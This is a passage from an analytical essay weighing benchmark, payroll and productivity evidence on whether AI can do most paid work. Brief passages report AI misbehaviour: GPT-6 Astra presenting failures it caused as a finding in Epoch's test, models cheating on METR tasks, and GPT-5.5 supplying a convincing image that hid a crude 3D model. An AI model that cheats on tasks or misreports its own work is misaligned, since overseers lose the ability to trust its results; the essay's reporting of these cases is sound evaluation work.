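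Checking is easier to automate in some areas than in others. A computer can test whether a program gives the right answers or whether each step of a formal proof follows, so human time need not be a limit there. No such test exists for a marketing plan or a diagnosis, so automating the check would mean having another AI judge the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this creates false confidence, because models tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 per cent of its reports. If a checker independently misses one in ten of those mistakes, 1 per cent of reports will contain an undetected error. A checker with the same training might miss eight in ten, leaving undetected errors in 8 per cent of reports.

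Copies of the same model should work well together because they are so similar, but they are bad at checking one another because they share the same blind spots. A firm could use a different developer's model to check their work, but that model might still share blind spots with them if it had learned from much the same text.

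## What tests of paid work show

The best AI model does about four in ten freelance projects at least as well as the professional originally paid to do them. However, when the research institute Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees. Both results, from November 2026, are more relevant to labour-based definitions of AGI than a mathematics score is, but they cover different work and use different standards.

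### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from work that freelancers had already finished. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per sample. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some projects from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep all but ten private so that developers cannot train models on them.

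An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to finish the project without asking questions. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the professional's. The index reports the share of projects that pass. Evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison and agreed 94 per cent of the time.

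One brief asked for two Halloween advertisements for Facebook, combining supplied pictures of recipes with a 20 per cent discount offer. Manus, a commercial AI agent, made them with an image generator and passed. Another brief asked for a 60-second animated video about a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voiceover. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed that brief in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, found that newer models' animations were smoother and matched the audio better, but that even the best was not good enough for a client to accept.

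The newest scores are on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page:

| Reported | Model | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

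Astra and Opus 5.5 differ by one project, too little to rank one above the other. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be luck, and Anthropic ran it at "high" effort, below its highest setting.

Some of the rise between October 2025 and July 2026 came from more generous test conditions. In 2025 the organisers limited spending to $30 a project. By July 2026 they allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours of work on a computer with more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the money ran out. These changes seem fair, since freelancers also have proper software and time to revise, but they mean the 2025 scores probably understated what those models could do.

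The index counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally, whereas OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what clients had paid for the projects each agent completed. Manus passed 2.5 per cent of projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, because it succeeded mostly at cheap ones. If Fable 5.2 also does better on cheaper projects, its share of the total value is below 41.3 per cent.

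### What the index excludes

The 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The organisers left out work for a variety of reasons:

- Physical work, such as local photography.
- Work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.
- Work that needs a team, such as project management.
- Open-ended roles without a finished product to judge.
- Work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's position in search results.
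- Testing a client's live website or other services.
- Collecting data from websites that forbid automated visitors.
- Desktop and mobile apps, which evaluators could not run in a web browser.
- Most legal work, because the files contain personal information.
- Content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of the projects.

The last exclusion, of work that AI already does well, lowers the score, and several of the others probably raise it. Leaving out easy projects makes sense in a test meant to track progress, because they would not separate one model from another, but the remaining projects are not a fair sample of remote work. Animation, computer-aided design and graphic design are among the largest categories in the index, while a typical office worker writes, reads and talks to people. The share of all remote work that Fable 5.2 could do might therefore be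 higher or lower than 41 per cent.

### GDPval and the missing Astra score

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests work that is closer to the charter's definition. OpenAI took nine large sectors of the US economy and selected the occupations in each whose workers earn the most in total, considering only occupations in which at least 60 per cent of tasks are digital. The 44 selected occupations include software developers, pharmacists and rental clerks. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied finished examples. Other experts in the same occupation then compared an AI's answer with a human's, without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI wins or ties.

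In the first results, experts rated AI work as equal to or better than human work in about half of the 220 tasks that OpenAI had made public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. The best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reports that Claude won or tied 81 per cent of the time on tasks for counter and rental clerks, but only 17 per cent for industrial engineers and 2 per cent for audio and video technicians. These differences are a reason not to rely on the average, but the figures for single occupations are unreliable. The public set has only about five tasks per occupation, so one unusual task can greatly change an occupation's result.

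AI could score above 50 per cent without outperforming people at most of the work in these occupations, because ties count as successes and the test leaves out the part of each job that isn't digital. If 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks are digital and AI matches experts at half of those, that amounts to 30 per cent of the occupation's tasks.

Scores for newer models come from an adapted version run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo rating scale, which means Sol should win about 56 per cent of comparisons between them. Astra took an average of 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have scored lower because it did less work. The Elo gap doesn't show how often either model matches a professional.

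The newsletter Tech Trenches pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval out of both Astra's launch announcement and its system card, the safety report published with the model. It said the omission was worth asking about because OpenAI was announcing "the AGI era" and GDPval was its own test of economic work. It also accepted that the omission does not disprove AGI and that a high score would not have proved it. The announcement instead gave results for other kinds of office work. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reported that Astra scored higher than Sol and took about 40 minutes a task, compared with 75 for Sol. A small drop on the adapted GDPval might explain the omission, but that is a guess about OpenAI's motives.

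### Business software and the choice of occupations

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether an agent can carry out business workflows with several steps and tools. LLM Stats' *AutomationBench*, a score tracker, at one time listed only Claude Fable 5, with 17.4 per cent. By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9 per cent and Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4, according to Anthropic's table. The receptionist's bookings and insurance forms are this kind of work, which is probably easier to hand over to an agent than a tree-care video because software can carry out each step directly.

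AutomationBench scores depend heavily on who runs the test. OpenAI's launch figures show a rise from 13.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4 for Astra, about three times as high. In Artificial Analysis's own version, the same two models scored 60 and 69 per cent, a relative increase of 15 per cent. Both versions rank the models in the same order, and AutomationBench is good evidence of progress on a common type of office work. But neither version gives a score for a human office worker, so the results cannot show whether AI outperforms people.

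Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests general-purpose agents that use a computer on difficult tasks. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reported that Fable 5 passed none of the hardest tasks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, so the zero is a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

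In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing test subjects by share of GDP or from the O\*NET database, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks are not worth the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where an expensive model will earn back its cost, but the wrong way to test the charter's definition, because "most" economically valuable work includes much ordinary work that a cheap model might do. An investor may still care more about GDPx than about GDPval, since a model could earn large sums in chip design long before it could do half of all paid work.

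### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Even so, all of this work would have been sent back if an employee had submitted it.

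A model can earn most of the marks on a task and still produce a useless result. In one pilot experiment, Astra had to test other models, and it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the rest of it was good. Fixing the mistake could also take longer than its share of the marks suggests, because somebody has to notice it and repeat the experiment.

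Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style from many examples, it included too much information, while a staff designer's chart was clean and simple. But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues removed basic charts from the test, and the institute now partly automates them. Removing a task that AI can do lowers its average score, as with the writing projects left out of the Remote Labor Index.

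In November the institute repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the employee standard. The tasks all come from Epoch AI, a small research organisation whose work is more specialised than that of most offices. But its staff have an advantage over outside testers because they know what they would accept from a colleague.

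### Trials in which people use AI

In most of the tests above, the AI works alone. Other studies measure how much faster people work with AI's help, which is a different question because a tool can save a worker hours without being able to do the job.

The best-known trial is METR's study of software developers in early 2025. It involved 16 developers and 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial is still a good reason to distrust workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, but it measured the slowdown with models that are now old and developers who already knew their code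 extremely well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, whom it paid $50 an hour, down from $150, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*. METR (2026) concluded that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made the benefit look smaller than it was. If AI saved five developers 40 per cent of their time and five others nothing, the average saving would be 20 per cent. If four of the first five stayed away, the average among the remaining six would be about 7 per cent. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considered its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

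Teams do not necessarily deliver software faster when individual developers work faster. Dubach, in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, argues that deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it still hold teams back. As in the task model, the slow steps limit total output.

At Anthropic the balance between people and agents has changed much further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools. But the study was not a randomised trial, and demand for Anthropic's product was growing rapidly, so AI tools may explain only part of the increase in sales.

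The study's more informative finding is that even employees in non-technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so people have built tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic employs unusually skilled users of AI and has reorganised its work around the technology, so other firms that deploy as many agents will probably find checking their output at least as difficult.

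### Why a high score is not a finished job

The tests with a human baseline judge a finished piece of work, whereas a job continues after the work is delivered. No test yet requires an AI to deal with a client who comes back weeks later with a problem, such as a floor plan that does not fit the flat. AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis, does imitate projects that last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. According to Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 met 66.1 per cent of the criteria and Astra 52.0 per cent. Length alone may not be the main obstacle. In the July results of the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful at projects that had taken people longer, contrary to the assumption behind estimates based on time horizons. Some short work was still too difficult for them, such as writing down music by ear.

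The tests also don't show whether an AI can discover what a client wants. The Remote Labor Index provides all the necessary information in every brief. A dental practice rarely writes such a brief for its receptionist, who learns on the job which patients are nervous and which dentist always runs late. Clear briefs make the test easier than real work, but it also bans questions, which makes it harder. A freelancer unsure what style of animation the tree-care company wanted could have sent a sketch and asked.

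An average also doesn't show how reliable a model is. Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent could mean that it would always complete the same 99 projects, or that it has about a 41 per cent chance of completing any project. A client could learn which kinds of project to hand over in the first case, but would have to check everything in the second. Even a high success rate may not be enough for repeated work. If the dental practice takes 100 bookings a week, an AI with a 98 per cent chance of getting each one right has only a 13 per cent chance of a week without a mistake.

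Checking can decide whether a given score saves any money. Suppose a freelancer charges $200, an attempt by AI costs $30, and it takes $20 of the client's time to check the result. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer after all. The average cost is then $50 plus $200 multiplied by the chance of failure:

| Chance that AI succeeds | Average cost | Compared with hiring the freelancer |
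|---|---|---|
| 21% | $208 | $8 more |
| 25% | $200 | The same |
| 41% | $168 | $32 less |
| 90% | $70 | $130 less |

At these invented prices, the client would lose money using a model with Astra's score on the index and save money using one with Fable 5.2's score. But if the attempt cost $150, the spending limit for Fable 5 in the July test, AI would have to succeed 85 per cent of the time for the client to break even.

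Clients may also find checking harder than the evaluators did, because they have no professional version to compare with the AI's. In the July test, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. Its convincing picture came from an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show would have found that the model was crude and misshapen.

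The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the evaluators' work with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. The judge ranked the models correctly, so it could help a developer choose between them, but a client who relied on it would have accepted many projects that human evaluators rejected.

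### How close the scores come to "most"

GDPval's occupations best match "economically valuable work", and the Remote Labor Index has the best recent comparison with people on whole projects. Neither includes physical work. In the invented economy used earlier to examine the charter's definition, desk work earned 60 per cent of wages. If the index perfectly represented that desk work by value, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 per cent would correspond to about 25 per cent of all wages (0.413 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25). An AI would need to score about 83 per cent to reach half of all wages through desk work alone.

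If "work" means only what people do at a computer, the threshold on the same test falls to just over 50 per cent, and Fable 5.2 is about nine percentage points short. The best score rose by more than 25 points between July and November 2026, so a model could well pass the threshold soon. That model would have matched professionals on most of the test's well-described projects, but the test excludes work with clients and colleagues.

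## What employment, wages and productivity show

Economic statistics do not yet show automation on the scale that labour-based definitions of AGI describe. If AI had taken over half of all paid work at little cost, and the displaced workers had moved to other tasks, output per hour would have roughly doubled. In the United States it has grown by about 2 per cent a year. The clearest change so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs, and economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

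Employment, wage and productivity statistics reflect how much AI is used, so they are only indirect evidence of what it could do. They also lag behind model releases. The most detailed payroll data end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

### Young workers in American payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how easily language models could automate an occupation's tasks. An occupation can be highly exposed even if nobody in it uses AI.

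Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to its starting level, young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than in the others. The gap was 15 per cent in data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

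The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used Claude to help them do the work themselves.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. The exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of this age group in 2022, so a difference of 21 percentage points in growth amounts to about 12 per cent of the group's jobs. The group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the missing jobs are at most about 1.2 per cent of the total. Employment rose by 6 per cent in the whole sample over the period, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

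### France and Canada

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI*, a study for the French central bank, that since the end of 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a fall of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. If a firm's hires and departures fall by the same number, its headcount is unaffected, so young people can find it much harder to get a job even when total employment does not change.

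Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, as CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports. The agency used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. It compared hiring rates in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with those in the six months before August 2026:

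| Jobs | Hiring rate in 2022 | Hiring rate in 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 15 to 29, low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% | −18% |
| Workers aged 15 to 29, AI could substitute for them | 3.2% | 3.0% | −6% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% | −24% |

Youth hiring therefore fell more in the jobs that AI affects least, the opposite of the American pattern. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20 per cent by mid-2026. Few teenagers work as programmers or accountants, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

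The Bank of Canada nevertheless found that, since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. This is compatible with the Statistics Canada result if more people are competing for the same openings. Suppose employers with 1,000 workers hire 30 people a month, and the number of applicants rises from 100 to 150. The hiring rate stays at 3 per cent, but the share of applicants who find a job falls from 30 to 20 per cent.

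### Rival explanations for the fall in youth hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's launch, and higher rates discourage firms from expanding. Iscenko and Millet (2026), the main critics of the Stanford finding, consider it a mistake to blame AI and propose interest rates as an alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusting for other differences between them:

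| Adjustment | Employment gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, but the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how rates affect office work. The timing is better evidence against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

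Remote work is harder to separate from AI. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people, perhaps because they are harder to train remotely. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and youth employment. The ADP data do not show this. In France, too, jobs that can be done from home are easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). Both explanations therefore apply to many of the same occupations.

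Adjusting for education changes the gap the most. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling. But AI may also hurt graduates especially, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the data are consistent with no gap.

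Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, notes that the hiring rate for coding jobs rose above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so the later fall could be a correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out computer occupations or technology firms. They also traced employment back to 2018 and found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. A correction should have ended once employment had lost the 13 points it gained, but it fell another 17.

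The size of the nationwide effect is much less certain. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the government's large American Community Survey. The survey result could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in American offices, but the evidence does not support applying the 19 per cent figure to all young workers in exposed jobs.

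### Pay in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but not only for young workers. Starting pay for young workers had no obvious relationship with exposure.

This is the reverse of Imas's prediction that AI would affect wages before employment, although pay could still adjust later. The data also exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid jobs exposed to AI. If a bank halved its analysts' bonuses, for example, the cut would not appear in the data.

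### Productivity and business use of AI

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). In July he told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that American output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is about 14 per cent in total, and he thought AI might have contributed half a percentage point of that.

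Free and instant automation of about 0.5 per cent of work would produce a gain of that size, according to the speed-up formula used earlier. Yet that gain is already close to Acemoglu's estimate for a decade, although he was estimating total factor productivity, not output per hour.

Other economists see a smaller effect from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to factors that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that productivity growth of roughly 2.5 per cent no longer looks like a technology boom once it is adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. For example, if a half-empty restaurant fills up, each waiter serves more meals an hour without any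 new technology.

Many firms use AI, but few use it intensively. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use it lightly or not at all. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April 2026. Two thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions. Of the firms using it, 31 per cent reported productivity gains, which amounts to about a fifth of all firms of that size. They expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in employment over the next three years.

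### Whether AI cannot do the work or firms have not adopted it

The effects would probably be weak if AI still cannot do most jobs well enough. They could also be weak if AI can do much of the work but firms have barely reorganised to use it, especially since the tasks that still need people can limit output in the meantime.

Furman leans towards slow adoption. He guesses that perhaps 10 per cent of firms have made large gains, while most have not really adopted AI and some have become less productive as their staff learn to use it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person Council did when he ran it. This is a thought experiment, however, and when Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, none met the standard it sets for employees.

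A trial that gave the same model to some workplaces and not others could distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose a chain of 100 dental practices picks 50 at random, gives their calls and insurance forms to an AI service and helps them reorganise. In the earlier example, this work took a receptionist 28 hours a week, and checking the AI's output took three. If receptionists at the 50 practices need only about three hours, with no more missed appointments or rejected claims than at the other 50, the AI can do the work. Adoption is then the obstacle if similar practices elsewhere still don't buy the service. The obstacle is the AI itself if receptionists in the trial spend most of the 28 hours correcting its mistakes, even with good training and software.

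Existing comparisons are less conclusive because nobody assigned AI at random. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 per cent in the American states that use Claude most. The decline was smallest in the states that use it least. This suggests that effects grow as adoption spreads, but employers in the states that use AI most may also have over-hired more during the pandemic and cut back since.

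The French finding that intensive users of AI employ about as many people as other firms is limited evidence that AI cannot yet replace workers. A firm that becomes more productive may win customers and hire more people, and a growing firm may have more money to spend on AI. In a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that heavier users of AI in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth. Hours of human work for each acceptable result, including time spent on checking and corrections, would therefore be a better measure than headcount. The trial would also have to use the same model throughout, because later gains might otherwise come from a better model rather than from practices learning to use the first one.

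## The argument that current trends lead to full automation

The argument that AI is on course for full automation of labour extends measured trends into the future. It has four premises:

1. Measured ability has risen steadily with compute and time.
2. The rise will continue.
3. The measurements cover what work requires.
4. Whatever they miss will yield to the same methods, or to AI that improves AI.

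There is strong evidence that AI capabilities have risen, but much weaker evidence that the rise extends to every kind of work. Most of the disagreement between forecasters is about whether it does.

### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. The AI is usually several times faster than a person.

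| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its estimate of the growth rate depends on the starting date, with horizons doubling every 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing The Information.

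The rise has been faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Astra reached roughly 40 hours by September.

Any single horizon is uncertain. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January set included 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Models also cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks this long as illegitimate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that errors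 in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since GPT-4 was therefore easier to achieve. But the rise from o3's two hours to Astra's week lies entirely above that easy range, and the time horizon still doubled about every four months.

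### From a day's task to a year's work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 250 times as long as an 8-hour task. Eight doublings multiply a horizon by 256, so they cover the distance:

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8 | 56 months | 32 months |
| 40 hours | 5.6 | 40 months | 23 months |

If the trend continues from Astra's release, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. These dates don't show when a year's work would be automated.

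One reason is that a 50 per cent horizon allows the model to fail half the time. METR's earlier estimates put the best models at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent success but only 3 to 4 hours for 80 per cent, according to Metavert. A simple curve comes close to that pattern:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h the 50 per cent horizon. On this curve the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h and the 99 per cent horizon is about a hundredth of it, so an AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 20 hours. This is only an illustration, because METR has not measured 99 per cent horizons, and measuring them would take many more tasks. If all the horizons double every four months, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 delays the date by two doublings, or eight months, and requiring 99 per cent delays it by more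 than two years.

The other reason is that most long stretches of work consist of shorter tasks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A receptionist's year is also mostly short tasks, since few of the calls and forms take longer than half an hour. Models passed a half-hour horizon long ago but still could not do a receptionist's job, so they must lack something other than a longer horizon.

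Where the short tasks depend on one another, small failure rates compound. Suppose a project has 50 weekly stages, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each stage right 99 per cent of the time finishes the project 61 per cent of the time, and one that gets each right half the time practically never does. In real projects a mistake is less likely to ruin the result, because a worker who notices it can go back and fix it, so noticing mistakes is at least as important as the ability to keep working on a long task.

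### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures progress without depending on anyone's choice of tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is 25 per cent, the loss is 1.39, and at 50 per cent it is 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. This means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rose by about 2 per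 cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss. Starting from 1.00, that loss falls to 0.80 and then to 0.64, so the second increase gains less than the first and takes ten times as much compute. A sharp acceleration therefore means that OpenAI increased compute extremely fast, found better methods, or had been doing badly before.

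A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), favours the last of these in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Consistent with this, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The same post says the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall should end once it has caught up, and results from a few more models should show whether the fall has ended.

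Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, but warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss has since broken its trend, while two indexes that combine many test results have not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output. A sevenfold acceleration in loss is therefore not evidence that useful ability has accelerated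 sevenfold.

### Whether the rise will continue

Reinforcement learning may also have temporarily sped up the trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when Grok 4 was among the newest models, argued that labs were rapidly scaling reinforcement learning up to the level of pretraining. Once they reached that level, the faster growth would end, and it would have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The prediction was sensible, but horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of a slowdown yet.

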